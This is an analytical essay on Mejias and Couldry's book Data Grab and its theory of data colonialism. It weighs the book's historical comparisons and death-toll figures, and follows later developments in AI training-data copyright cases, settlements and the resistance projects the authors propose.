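# Data Grab (2024) by Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry: its argument about colonialism, AI and Big Tech

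## From a theory of data colonialism to a popular book, 2016–2024

*Data Grab: The New Colonialism of Big Tech and How to Fight Back* (2024), by Ulises A. Mejias and Nick Couldry, is a book for general readers about what technology companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon do with the data they collect. Mejias and Couldry argue that the mass collection of data is a new stage of colonialism, comparable with the European seizure of land, resources and labour that began in 1492. Mejias, who grew up in Mexico, teaches communication studies at the State University of New York at Oswego. Couldry, who grew up in London, is a media sociologist at the London School of Economics. Mejias told Prithwi (2025), in *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab*, that neither of them is a historian of colonialism.

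The idea of data colonialism came to Mejias while he was reading the Requerimiento, a Spanish declaration of 1513 that conquistadors read aloud to indigenous people before attacking them, in a language the listeners did not speak. It reminded him of the terms of use that people accept when they install an app, which are also legal, abstract and hard for most of the people they bind to understand. He took the idea to Couldry, and they began working together in January 2016. They presented their work at a conference in Colombia in July 2017, put a first article online in 2018 and published an academic book, *The Costs of Connection*, in 2019. In June 2020 they and the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte founded Tierra Común, a network of mainly Latin American scholars and activists against data colonialism. Meanwhile, Penguin's British arm had decided that the academic book could be the basis for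 a popular one and asked them to write it. They wrote *Data Grab* between June 2022 and mid-June 2023.

Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, as a metaphor, and Couldry and Mejias credit them in their own survey of the field, *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*. The publisher is therefore a little generous in billing Mejias and Couldry as "founders of the concept of data colonialism". Their contribution was to insist that data colonialism is not a metaphor.

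### What the term means

*Data Grab* defines data colonialism as a social order in which "the continuous extraction of data from our lives" produces great wealth and great inequality across the world. It begins when companies convert parts of people's lives into data for profit, so digitising something is not enough on its own. Mejias and Couldry object to the use of data for profit alone, without public control, but not to data as such.

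The thesis has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, which many people could accept, old colonial relations still shape how technology companies behave, for example when Facebook offers its own restricted form of the internet in Africa. In the strong version, taking data is itself a seizure of resources on a par with the original seizure of land, and may lay the ground for a new kind of capitalism as the seizure of land did for the old kind. Couldry and Mejias hold the strong version, which needs defending.

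The obvious rival to data colonialism is surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model in which firms track behaviour, predict it and profit from the predictions. Couldry and Mejias find the idea useful but think it needs more history. As they read Zuboff, surveillance capitalism is a recent, deviant form of American capitalism, and governments could rein it in and return capitalism to a healthy path. They argue that capitalism was never on a healthy path, because colonial plunder and slave plantations financed the early factories, and that reforming a few companies would therefore leave the underlying order intact. Economic historians have long disagreed about how much of industrialisation colonial profits paid for, and Couldry and Mejias side with those who think it was a lot. Their theory also covers China and the role of states everywhere, while Zuboff is mainly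 concerned with citizens of the United States and Europe. This summary of Zuboff comes from proponents of a competing theory, though they acknowledge that she also draws colonial parallels.

### The telegraph and the Four X's

The book opens in what is now Zimbabwe. In the late nineteenth century the British South Africa Company, under Cecil Rhodes, was stringing telegraph wire across Matabeleland, the country of the Northern Ndebele. Advisers to their king, Lobengula, suspected that the white men meant to tie him up with it. Even after they were told what a telegraph was for, they saw no need for one, since they had drums and smoke signals. The company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893 and put down further uprisings in 1896. One pretext for war was that local people were stealing the copper wire. The telegraph helped the company send alerts and coordinate its troops. By 1930 European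 migrants, who made up 5 per cent of the population, had received about half the land, some 49 million acres.

The advisers misunderstood the mechanism but were right about the purpose. Mejias and Couldry take this to show that a technology can work as advertised, and even be useful, even as it is used to carry out a seizure. They tell a similar story about the electric grid in British India's Madras Presidency, which lit hospitals and cinemas and also powered weapons factories and prison fences. The Matabeleland story is a limited guide to data, though, because the wire mattered there for connecting soldiers.

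To generalise from such cases, Mejias and Couldry borrow a formula from strategy video games such as *Sid Meier's Colonization* (1994): explore, expand, exploit, exterminate. When colonising land, European powers and their chartered companies explored by sending missions to find places they could control. They expanded by founding colonies where they could take labour and resources by force, and exploited those colonies through a trading system that turned the resources into wealth at home. They exterminated opposition, and other ways of living with it.

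With data, exploring and expanding more or less merge. The territory is daily life, including shopping, friendships, the home, health records and the commute. Companies keep finding new parts of it to record, and they set up platforms and workplaces as what Mejias and Couldry call data territories, where recording is continuous. Exploitation happens at two levels. A company can use one person's data to profile them or target them with advertising. It can also pool many people's data to make decisions about whole groups, as when it trains an algorithm that goes on to discriminate by race or medical condition.

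The fourth X, "exterminate", is much harder to apply to data, because nobody dies when a browser logs a search. Mejias and Couldry admit that here "the picture is more complex", and they widen the term to include the destruction of economic and social alternatives, which colonisers also carried out. Monocultures made money for the coloniser but left the colonised less able to feed themselves; the Dutch coffee harvest in the East Indies grew from a hundred pounds in 1711 to twelve million in 1723. Cheap British cloth ruined Indian spinners and weavers. In 1763 London ordered the governor of Quebec to refuse any law setting up manufactures that might hurt Britain. For data, Mejias and Couldry cite Big Tech's anti-competitive practices, the power of a few firms over what counts as normal or true, and Meta's part in spreading hate during the genocidal violence in Myanmar.

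Defined this broadly, "exterminate" also covers much of ordinary capitalism, such as the ruin of English handloom weavers by machine-made cloth. Most of the argument about data is a forecast, and Mejias and Couldry write of "potential consequences" that will take time to unfold. The killing in Myanmar has already happened, but people with weapons did it and Facebook carried the incitement, which is closer to the telegraph's role than to extermination. Mejias and Couldry also note that one in three people lived under colonial rule as late as 1945 and that about one in three now has a Facebook account. They offer this only as a resemblance in scale, and it seems to go no further, since a person can close a Facebook account.

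### The death tolls

The book gives figures for the older, literal extermination, including 175 million indigenous people in the Americas and 100 million people in India. Both numbers have some basis, but they need more explanation than Mejias and Couldry give.

The American figure matches the one in Smith (2019), *Counting the Dead*. Smith started from the demographer Russell Thornton's estimate that about 75 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. Fewer than 5 million indigenous people remained by 1900, a fall of about 70 million. The number of deaths was higher than that, because people born during the decline also died. Thornton had given Smith a rough estimate by email that 12 million indigenous people died between 1492 and 1900 in what is now the contiguous United States, where the population fell by about 5 million. The ratio of deaths to population decline there was therefore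 almost 2.5. Smith applied this ratio to the whole hemisphere, multiplying 70 million by 2.5 to get 175 million deaths.

So the total depends on applying one scholar's rough estimate for one region to two continents. The multiplication does not separate deaths that conquest hastened from deaths that would have happened anyway over four centuries. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) used 119 published regional estimates to estimate a population of 60.5 million before 1492, with an interquartile range of 44.8 to 78.2 million. They calculate that epidemics reduced this population by about 90 per cent within a century. In an article for PRI (2019), the team put the deaths at 56 million by the beginning of the 1600s. This lower number measures one century's loss and the higher one four centuries' deaths, so it does not refute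 the higher one, but it is better supported. Smith lists estimates of the starting population from 8.4 million to 145 million and says there is no consensus.

Disease killed more people than anything else, as Smith also says. Mejias and Couldry list it among the causes but place all 175 million deaths "at the hands of" the colonial powers. There is a case for this. The historian David Stannard, whom Smith quotes, argues that disease and genocide usually worked together, and Thornton adds that forced labour, removal and changes of diet often combined with disease to reduce the population. The colonisers were therefore responsible for much of the dying, though that doesn't mean all of it was deliberate killing.

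For India, the number corresponds to an estimate by Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, who presented it to a wide public in Al Jazeera's *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*. They counted excess deaths, meaning deaths above a normal rate, so the total depends on which rate is taken as normal. If the death rate of the 1880s is the baseline, there were some 50 million excess deaths from 1891 to 1920. A lower baseline, borrowed from early modern England, gives 165 million for 1881 to 1920. Their figure of 100 million is a round number between the two. Mejias and Couldry write that this many Indians "were exterminated during British rule", a strong verb for a rise in mortality over forty years. According to Hickel's *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy does not challenge the scale of the deaths but denies that British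 rule explains them. Developing Economics' *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (2023) defended Sullivan and Hickel on the ground that they had never investigated what caused the famines. If that is right, their estimate alone does not justify the word "exterminated".

Colonial conquest killed enormous numbers of people by any of these estimates. A higher toll is awkward for the argument about data because it makes the fourth X harder to apply there.

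### Six similarities and the differences

Mejias and Couldry say that to compare is not to equate, and they decline to match, say, the Dutch East India Company with Google's parent company. They do claim six similarities between the two colonialisms:

1. Both appropriate resources that the takers treat as "just there". Once these were land, natural wealth and labour; now they are human life in the form of data.
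2. Both use what they take to build a social and economic order that locks the taking in.
3. States and companies do it together. Crowns licensed trading companies, and today's firms form alliances with governments. (The authors' "social quantification sector" covers every company and public body that turns social life into data.)
4. Both damage the environment. Mining runs through the whole history, and data centres add their demand for energy and water.
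5. Both set a small elite over a large exploited population, and the new form often deepens the racial and gender inequalities of the old.
6. Both need a civilising narrative, a story of progress that makes the taking look like a gift.

Partnership with the state, environmental damage and inequality would describe the oil industry about as well as they describe data extraction. Mejias and Couldry would probably answer that oil is colonial too, since they trace its power to control of former colonial territories. But then a reader cannot use those features to tell whether data extraction is colonial or merely capitalist and large. The argument that it is colonial has to rest mostly on the appropriation and the lock-in.

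Data and land differ most in how they are appropriated, as Mejias and Couldry concede. Economists call data nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same data without using it up. Settlers who took Ndebele land deprived the Ndebele of it, but a company that copies someone's location history does not take the history away from them. The person loses control over who uses the record, and any share in what it earns. "Grab" is therefore a looser word for data than for land, though the taking is still not harmless. Companies can exploit a data set endlessly, whereas land yields only so much. A platform can also shut others out of data that everyone could, in principle, share. In an essay of May 2024, Couldry and Mejias put the owner's exclusive control at the centre of the new inequality.

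In the book, Mejias and Couldry mainly reply that extraction is only the first step in building an order, and that the comparison should be between the orders. In their academic survey, they concede three further differences. Physical violence plays a smaller part today, because data extraction can build on two centuries of capitalist social relations. Power has two poles, China and the West. The new colonialism may also disrupt ways of life less visibly, and on a different timescale. To critics who have pressed them on violence, they answer that colonial methods always varied, while a few people's claim to the world's resources stayed constant.

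Mejias and Couldry ultimately prefer to say that data colonialism makes the injustices of the old colonialism worse, rather than that it resembles the old colonialism. On this view, colonialism never stopped, and data colonialism is one more form of it, alongside settler colonialism and plantation colonialism. In an interview with D'Alton, they mentioned workers in the Philippines who are paid very little to watch violent videos so that others never have to see them. Mejias gave Prithwi the example of gig work in rich countries, where many of the workers are migrants who cannot get formal jobs, and algorithms can then push their wages down.

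The compounding claim is more modest than the one in the book's subtitle, and probably easier to defend. Someone could accept that the data industry does the most harm to people whom colonialism had already made poor, and still deny that collecting data is itself colonial. Researchers could also test the compounding claim place by place. Mejias told Prithwi that he and Couldry worked on theory and left the detailed case studies to others.

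### The Requerimiento and Google Chrome

Data Grab also discusses in full the comparison that started the project. Spanish soldiers would read the Requerimiento as they entered a town or village in the middle of the night. If the inhabitants did not submit to Spain and the Church, the soldiers would "make war against you in all ways and manners that we can", enslave them and their families, and take their goods. Many people fled before the reading. The Spaniards tied some to trees to make them listen and lured others with cheap gifts. One chief of the Cenú people insisted on an explanation, and after hearing it he said that a pope who gave away land that was not his must be drunk, and a king who accepted it must be mad.

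Mejias and Couldry compare this with the Google Chrome browser's terms of service, which they date to 2007. Users gave Google a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free, and non-exclusive license" to reproduce, adapt, publish and distribute any content they submitted, posted or displayed through the service. Mejias and Couldry see a similarity in method, because a first act of dispossession needs language that people do not fully understand until it is too late. They acknowledge that Google will not enslave anyone and that refusing Chrome does not mean death. They add that later versions of the terms are milder because the extraction is already well under way and "blunt language is no longer necessary".

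Nobody accepted Chrome's terms in 2007, because Google did not release even a test version until 2 September 2008. A day later, users were complaining about the content licence in section 11, as Boulton (2008) reported in *Google Chrome Loses Luster over EULA, Privacy Concerns*. Google reworded the section the same day, according to the BBC's *Google tweaks Chrome licence text* (2008). The new version was a single sentence saying that users kept their copyright and other rights, and Google applied it retroactively to everyone who had downloaded the browser.

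Rebecca Ward, Chrome's senior product counsel, explained that Google reused one set of legal terms for many products and that some of those terms did not suit a browser. A Google employee posted her statement in Cutts's *Google does not want rights to things you do using Chrome*. A company needs a copyright licence to show readers a blog it hosts, but not to supply a browser. The Register (2008) joked that a paralegal firm called Cut 'n' Paste had drafted the terms. Google had every reason to plead carelessness, but SCL's *Schadenfreude Fest* (2008), written for technology lawyers, also judged that it was probably an oversight.

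The date 2007 most likely comes from the general terms that Google (2007) kept in force from April of that year until March 2012. They contain the same licence, but the book leaves out the sentences on either side of it. In the first, users keep their copyright. The second limits the licence to a "sole purpose", letting Google show, distribute and promote its services. A more serious problem for the example is that the licence, in section 11, covers content such as writing and photographs. Google collected data about people's behaviour under section 7 instead, which dealt with personal data and sent users to the company's privacy policy.

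The evidence doesn't support the story about softening either. Google removed the clause from Chrome's terms within about a day because people had read it and objected. At that point the browser had hardly any users to extract data from. One commenter under Cutts's post remarked that the language was perfectly clear. Much the same had happened with Google Docs the year before. The general terms that Google (2012) introduced allowed the company to use content to improve its services and develop new ones, so in that respect the permission grew. Chrome users are under the general terms again today, through the additional terms that Google (2025) attaches to the browser, though Google now states that its content licence doesn't affect data protection rights.

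The same 2007 document contained a better example. Under section 2, using a service counted as accepting the terms. Under section 7, users agreed in a single sentence to whatever the privacy policy allowed, and under section 19 Google could change the terms and treat continued use as consent. These terms are a fair match for the Requerimiento as a ritual of consent, and they cover the right kind of data. The two still differ in force, because Indigenous people who refused the Requerimiento faced war and slavery, while Google replaced section 11 after users refused it.

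## Generative AI and Big Tech power, 2023–2026

In July 2023, a few weeks after Mejias and Couldry had finished writing, Google revised its privacy policy to reserve the right to "use publicly available information to help train Google's AI models". They added this to the book's introduction. It suits their argument better than the Chrome licence does, because people who disliked Chrome's terms could avoid the browser, while someone who posts on another company's website may never have seen Google's policy and is given no option to refuse it.

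### Culture as raw material

Most of the data that *Data Grab* describes comes from companies watching people. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, learns from training data, and much of that data is work people made on purpose. To imitate Jane Austen or the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti, a model has to analyse their work and that of many other writers and musicians. Mejias and Couldry add that it may draw on the reader's own videos and voice messages. They write that "our collective cultural and social products" have become raw material for AI.

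Mejias and Couldry's main example is MusicLM, a Google program that turns a written request, such as one for calming flutes and guitars, into a tune. Google trained it on 280,000 hours of music, which would take 32 years to play without a break. They think it "not likely" that Google paid to license all of it, but this is a guess, as is their suggestion that Google delayed the release because it feared lawsuits. The version Google released, free of charge, would not imitate named artists. For Mejias and Couldry, this protects Google against copyright claims but changes nothing for musicians, whose recordings helped to build a machine that will do their work faster and more cheaply. Their objection would apply even if MusicLM's output never resembled an existing song.

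Unlike a click, a song usually has an identifiable owner and a price, so the loss is easier to see when a company takes it, and a licence is an ordinary remedy. Songs also fit the definition of data colonialism less well, because it requires continuous extraction and a company needs to copy a recording only once. Couldry has since described extraction that is continuous. In an October 2025 keynote, he argued that people who use AI hand over how they ask questions, generate ideas and revise their goals, and that this becomes training data too (summarised in Bruns 2025, *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*).

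In *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a review by a legal scholar at Yale, Arun (2025) objects to the phrase "raw material" on the grounds that data has no raw form, since whoever builds a data set decides how to classify people. Arun suggests that recording data may be less like stealing a community's oil than like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. This objection works well against the book's account of profiling but has less force against its account of generative AI, because novels and songs exist before anyone collects them.

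### Data territories and the companies that run them

Couldry told Alves and Morato, in *Interview with Nick Couldry*, that a data territory is a space designed for the optimal extraction of data. A company builds one when it arranges a whole marketplace so that it can record every movement, rather than just noting what sells, as a shopkeeper might. According to Mavrlja's (2024) review, *Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab*, the book finds such spaces in farming, policing, healthcare, education and work. Each chapter opens with an invented character who faces one of the consequences.

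In November 2023 Couldry stretched the term much further. The abstract of his talk, ZeMKI's *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab* (2023), describes AI as treating "the whole world of human communicative production as its data territory". But nobody designed newspaper archives or old web forums so that AI companies could train on them. A chatbot fits the original definition much better, because one company builds the space and can keep what people type there.

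The social quantification sector runs and supplies such spaces. Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft) and four Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi) dominate it, but Mejias and Couldry also draw attention to little-known firms. Lasso, an American health marketer, sells a tool that assembles audiences from diagnoses, medications, procedures and insurance data, and can refresh them weekly. Lasso says it complies with US health data rules. It relies on data processing by Xandr, which Microsoft bought for $1 billion in 2022. Breaking up Google would do nothing about Lasso, so Mejias and Couldry do not blame the data grab on "a few rogue companies".

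Mejias and Couldry also blame the governments that work with these companies. Arun thinks they could go further, because they treat law mainly as a restraint. Contract and trade secret law lets companies keep exclusive control of the data they collect. Technology companies also lobby for laws that suit them, such as California's Proposition 22, which lets Uber and Lyft classify their drivers as independent contractors. This criticism supports Mejias and Couldry's argument, because it explains how the partnership works without a deal between a minister and a chief executive.

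In February 2025, Couldry and Mejias (2025) applied their theory to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in *Data colonialism comes home to the US*. Donald Trump had put Elon Musk in charge of DOGE, a cost-cutting team that sought access to federal databases. In excerpts quoted by the Berkman Klein Center under the same title, they argued that surveillance capitalism could no longer explain events because the aim was "not merely to make money by tracking what users do", and that the alliance between Musk and Trump "makes absolute sense within colonial history".

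Mejias and Couldry have a point about Zuboff, whose theory concerns firms that sell predictions. But DOGE also gutted 18F, the government's own digital services agency, and ended some public data sets, which a theory about accumulating data does not obviously predict. And governments held tax and benefit records long before Musk arrived, so the new element was who could see them.

### Convenience, connection and superior intelligence

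European colonisers justified themselves with Christianity and Western science. One of the book's examples is the New England Company, founded in 1649, which ran missions and schools in British colonies under its first president, the chemist Robert Boyle. Mejias and Couldry find three such civilising narratives in today's data industry: that giving up data makes life easier, that it connects people, and that AI is smarter than humans.

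Mavrlja describes how the book criticizes Big Tech's promises. Companies advertise a safer home, but buyers get convenience that is hard to decline. They promise connection while gaining a privileged hold on telecommunications in poorer countries and a business model that spreads disinformation. The book's introduction mentions OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's belief that the chance to solve humanity's problems with AI justifies the risk of massive disruption. Mejias and Couldry say they are not against science and acknowledge that some of these dreams are coming true "for a select few".

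Mejias and Couldry also expect little from AI ethics or from keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or can overrule a system's decisions. According to Mavrlja, they argue that such measures do little about the colonial and capitalist assumptions under which the technology developed. For example, someone who reviews an automated loan refusal can reverse it, but the review comes long after a company has collected the data, and the reviewer has no say in whether it should have. This limits what oversight can achieve, but oversight is still worth having because wrongful refusals also do harm.

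### From no one's land to the captured mind

Mejias and Couldry make their fullest statement about training data in a 2024 Truthout essay, *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*. They argue that AI companies treat online content as "just there for the taking", in the same way that British colonisers claimed Australia as terra nullius, land belonging to no one, although people had lived there for millennia.

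Novelists, artists and newspapers had begun to sue by then, but Mejias and Couldry thought copyright too narrow a remedy. No prominent cases concerned the emails, photos and videos of ordinary people. They see a deeper injustice in a way of making profit that treats human life, in the form of data, as a free input, which paying famous authors would not change. They also warn that a resource is almost impossible to reclaim once it has been taken. Governments, for example, still cite the colonial doctrine of discovery when they deny Indigenous people rights over land.

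The comparison fits the companies' behaviour better than their legal argument. They scraped first and argued about permission later. But a company that pleads fair use accepts that somebody owns the work and says that it needs no permission for this particular use, whereas terra nullius denied that there was an owner at all. Copyright is also wider than the essay suggests. People generally own the copyright in the photos they take and the emails they write. The remedy is too narrow mostly because few of them have enough money at stake to hire a lawyer.

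In the October 2025 keynote, Couldry broadened his argument to three stages, in Bruns's summary: companies turned daily life into data, then used social media to harvest attention, and are now using AI to capture "the human mind itself". Employers treat AI use as a core skill, while workers keep correcting its mistakes and may lose skills of their own. Users support all this willingly, and Couldry said it was not a revolution from above. That July, he had applied his argument more narrowly in *When the hypernudge becomes the rule in platform advertising* (2025), which examined Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Meta's AI could replace advertising agencies.

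"Capture" covers two different complaints here. A company that trains on a novelist's books without paying has taken something. If the novelist then comes to rely on a chatbot for plots, the company has made a customer dependent, which may be worse but isn't a seizure. Evidence of the taking would not establish the dependence, and Couldry raised the loss of skills only as a possibility.

### Who gets paid

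The largest payment so far comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Three authors sued it in 2024 over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that acquiring them through piracy was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reported. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers'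 fees at roughly $101.5 million.

The first instalment of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement went out in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 a book for nearly 450,000 books. Self-published authors keep all of it, while traditionally published authors by default split it equally with their publishers, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). That leaves a traditionally published author about $1,100 a book for now. Anthropic's flotation has made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The entire settlement equals less than 2 per cent of the $81.3 billion offering.

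Mejias and Couldry could find support in the settlement. Anthropic is paying for how it got the books, and on Alsup's reasoning a company that buys a copy of a book can train on it without paying the author anything more. Faisal says Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books, so the settlement probably leaves many of them out, even allowing for duplicates. But 482,000 books is still a lot, and $1.5 billion is more than Mejias and Couldry had reason to expect in early 2024, when they wrote that the lawsuits were going badly for creators.

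Licensing follows the same pattern. The 2024 essay mentions the publisher Axel Springer and the discussion site Reddit, both of which had sold AI companies access to their content. Reddit's users wrote its posts but were not party to the deal. People who train models by hand do get paid, but badly. Arun points to workers in Kenya who labelled data to make ChatGPT less violent and racist in dominant languages, though the model is unlikely to be proficient in the workers' own languages. Their case is probably the AI industry's best evidence for Mejias and Couldry's claim that data colonialism compounds the inequalities of the old colonialism.

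### The companies' case

In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) reported on 5 November that US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. The companies rely on fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the new use transforms the original and how it affects the original's market.

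In the biggest pending case, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that a trade association for technology companies told the court that developers analyse works in training and do not copy them "to be consumed or distributed". PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. That figure comes from a party to the case, and it doesn't answer Mejias and Couldry, who object to what goes into the model whether or not it comes out again.

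PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) sets out the publishers' reply that neither training on articles nor retrieving them to answer a user's question is fair use, and that they never gave implied permission. Some supporters of OpenAI attack the idea of "market dilution", in which a flood of machine-made work lowers the value of the originals even if it copies none of them. That idea is close to the book's example of machine-made cloth and the Indian weavers.

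Fair use's other supporters are more awkward for Mejias and Couldry. OpenAI's list of 20 briefs includes filings from a venture capital firm, but also from library associations, the American Council of the Blind and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backed neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks training was likely fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. Many of these groups exist to keep knowledge open. A rule requiring a licence for every analysis of a text would suit the owners of large catalogues and the companies rich enough to pay them.

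That does not resolve the complaint, because fair use can let a company train a model on everybody's work without requiring the company to open up that model.

The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times copyright case. It told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. This is better evidence of a partnership between states and companies than DOGE was, because the government is directly defending the taking of training data.

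Judges have been less reliable partners. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law to train a competing legal search engine. It was the first appeals ruling on fair use in AI training, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) noted. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers soon asked how far the reasoning would reach, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Even some authors disliked the result, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called a disservice to fair use. Thomson Reuters is itself a large data company, and it was protecting its own collection from a start-up that has since closed.

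### Whether AI is smarter than humans

In mid-2023 Mejias and Couldry could write of machines that "purportedly can solve problems better than humans". By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so "purportedly" is no longer accurate, at least in mathematics.

Couldry told Alves and Morato that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for probabilistic prediction, which can usefully supplement or support human knowledge. But describing how a model works does not establish the limits of what it can do, and a system that settles a question no person could settle does more than supplement human knowledge. In his keynote, Couldry also treated general AI as far away and possibly unattainable, a view that was reasonable for years but is now much harder to defend.

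The rest of the argument doesn't depend on AI being overrated. A civilising narrative can be true. The electric lights in Madras's hospitals, for example, worked. The narrative becomes an alibi when someone uses a true claim about what a technology can do to settle the separate question of who should own it. A model's ability to prove a theorem doesn't settle whether its maker should have paid for the training data or who should receive the profits.

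AI can also benefit the public while a company keeps control of it. Anyone can read and build on a published proof that an AI model found, so "a select few" understates how many people AI already benefits. But a company usually keeps the model, sets its price and decides who may use it. It is hard to say how much of the model's value comes from other people's writing, because developers start with an enormous stock of human text but also train models by trial and error on problems that a computer can check.

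Couldry's emphasis seems to have shifted. In its description of *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026), scheduled for 26 November, the publisher grants that the calculative power of Big Tech's AI "cannot be doubted" and asks whether humanity is entering the wrong social contract with it. This is a better position to argue from, because the terms of that contract matter more as the models improve.

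## The proposals for resistance and what became of them

The final chapter of *Data Grab* is a "playbook for resistance" with three plays: working within the system, against it and beyond it. Mejias and Couldry borrowed the scheme from Latin American activists. According to Mavrlja, the playbook includes practical advice for people acting in their communities, workplaces and universities.

### Within, against and beyond

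Working within the system mostly means getting governments to regulate. In their 2024 Truthout essay, Mejias and Couldry ask for antitrust laws, consumer protection laws and laws that protect cultural work and heritage. They see why people want to abandon mainstream politics but think that would be counterproductive. Mejias told Prithwi that employees who object to their own company's projects are also working within the system.

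Working against the system covers unions, protest, environmental organising, and campaigns against the use of data technologies in war, surveillance and the persecution of migrants. It also includes Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves and their culture. Working beyond the system means putting data to social and democratic uses, which requires both new technologies and new ways of rejecting technology. Mejias and Couldry call this perhaps the hardest and most important task, but it is also the vaguest in their essay.

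Mejias and Couldry insist on all three because each has an obvious gap. A platform keeps running after someone quits it. Regulation can make extraction fairer without reducing it. They told D'Alton that the European Union's data protection law relies on consent, which companies often obtain through market pressure, and that the EU's newer AI Act aims to help AI markets work more fairly. Mejias told Prithwi that protesters who ignore elections won't get far, and neither will voters who cannot imagine an alternative.

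This argument is persuasive, but partly because it defines the problem as an entire social order, which no single measure could be enough to change. The three levels also don't help a union or a small charity with one paid organiser choose where to start.

The chapter before the playbook, "Voices of Defiance", discusses people who witnessed colonialism and critics from an earlier computer age. Mejias and Couldry write in Truthout that no colonised society has undone colonialism decisively and permanently, but that people who could not resist with the body could resist "with the mind". Their argument draws on a tradition that includes the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that colonial hierarchies of race and knowledge outlived formal independence. On that view, a new law or a new owner could leave those hierarchies in place, so people also have to imagine other ways of using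 data. To describe this, the book borrows the phrase "a world in which many worlds fit" from the Zapatistas, the movement for land rights in Chiapas, Mexico.

It also explains why Mejias and Couldry won't give readers a short list of steps. Mejias told Prithwi that audiences in rich countries often ask for one, while audiences in the Global South more readily accept that there may be no "five easy steps" and that people may have to survive with dignity while they work on something slower. That is fair as history, but the book's subtitle promises to explain "How to Fight Back", so it is reasonable to ask for steps.

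### Tierra Común's list

Mejias and Couldry's own network nevertheless published a list of ten ways to resist in *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), which also includes nine case studies and a lexicon. Couldry wrote the introduction and co-wrote a chapter, but Mejias is not among the contributors.

Most of the toolkit's ten points fit the playbook. Supporting strong legislation against platform abuse and market concentration is work within the system, organising a community and fighting for exploited data workers is work against it, and developing community models of data governance is work beyond it. The toolkit is more demanding than the playbook in one respect, because it includes a duty to seek reparations for harm done with data. It begins with a step one person can take today, noticing where data collection operates in daily life. The tenth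 point, "Add your own actions!", leaves the list open.

The case studies start from a place and usually an opponent. They include resistance to mining in Chiapas, to a Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, and to surveillance in Recife, Brazil. Others deal with automated licence plate readers in the American Midwest and with scams on Brazilian platforms. These specifics make resistance easier to picture than the playbook's levels do. But a mine is very different from a browser's terms of service, and the range of cases stretches "data colonialism" to cover conflicts that people would probably have fought without the term.

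### Te Hiku Media

Arun mentions a more constructive example from the book's hopeful ending: Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Five Māori tribes own it collectively. It has archived its programmes since 1990 and wanted software to transcribe them, but nobody had enough transcribed Māori speech to train a model.

Te Hiku's staff began by asking elders to come to the station and read phrases aloud. That did not produce enough speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, so they invited the public to read phrases too. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which yielded more than 300 hours of recordings.

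Te Hiku later built a transcription service, a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, a pronunciation app. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written by Te Hiku staff, reports that the training data for transcription grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and that the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, fell from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. Later that year, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, put accuracy at 92 per cent and said the big technology companies' tools were worse (RNZ, *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, 2024). Speech recognition changes quickly, so Te Hiku may have lost that lead in the two years since.

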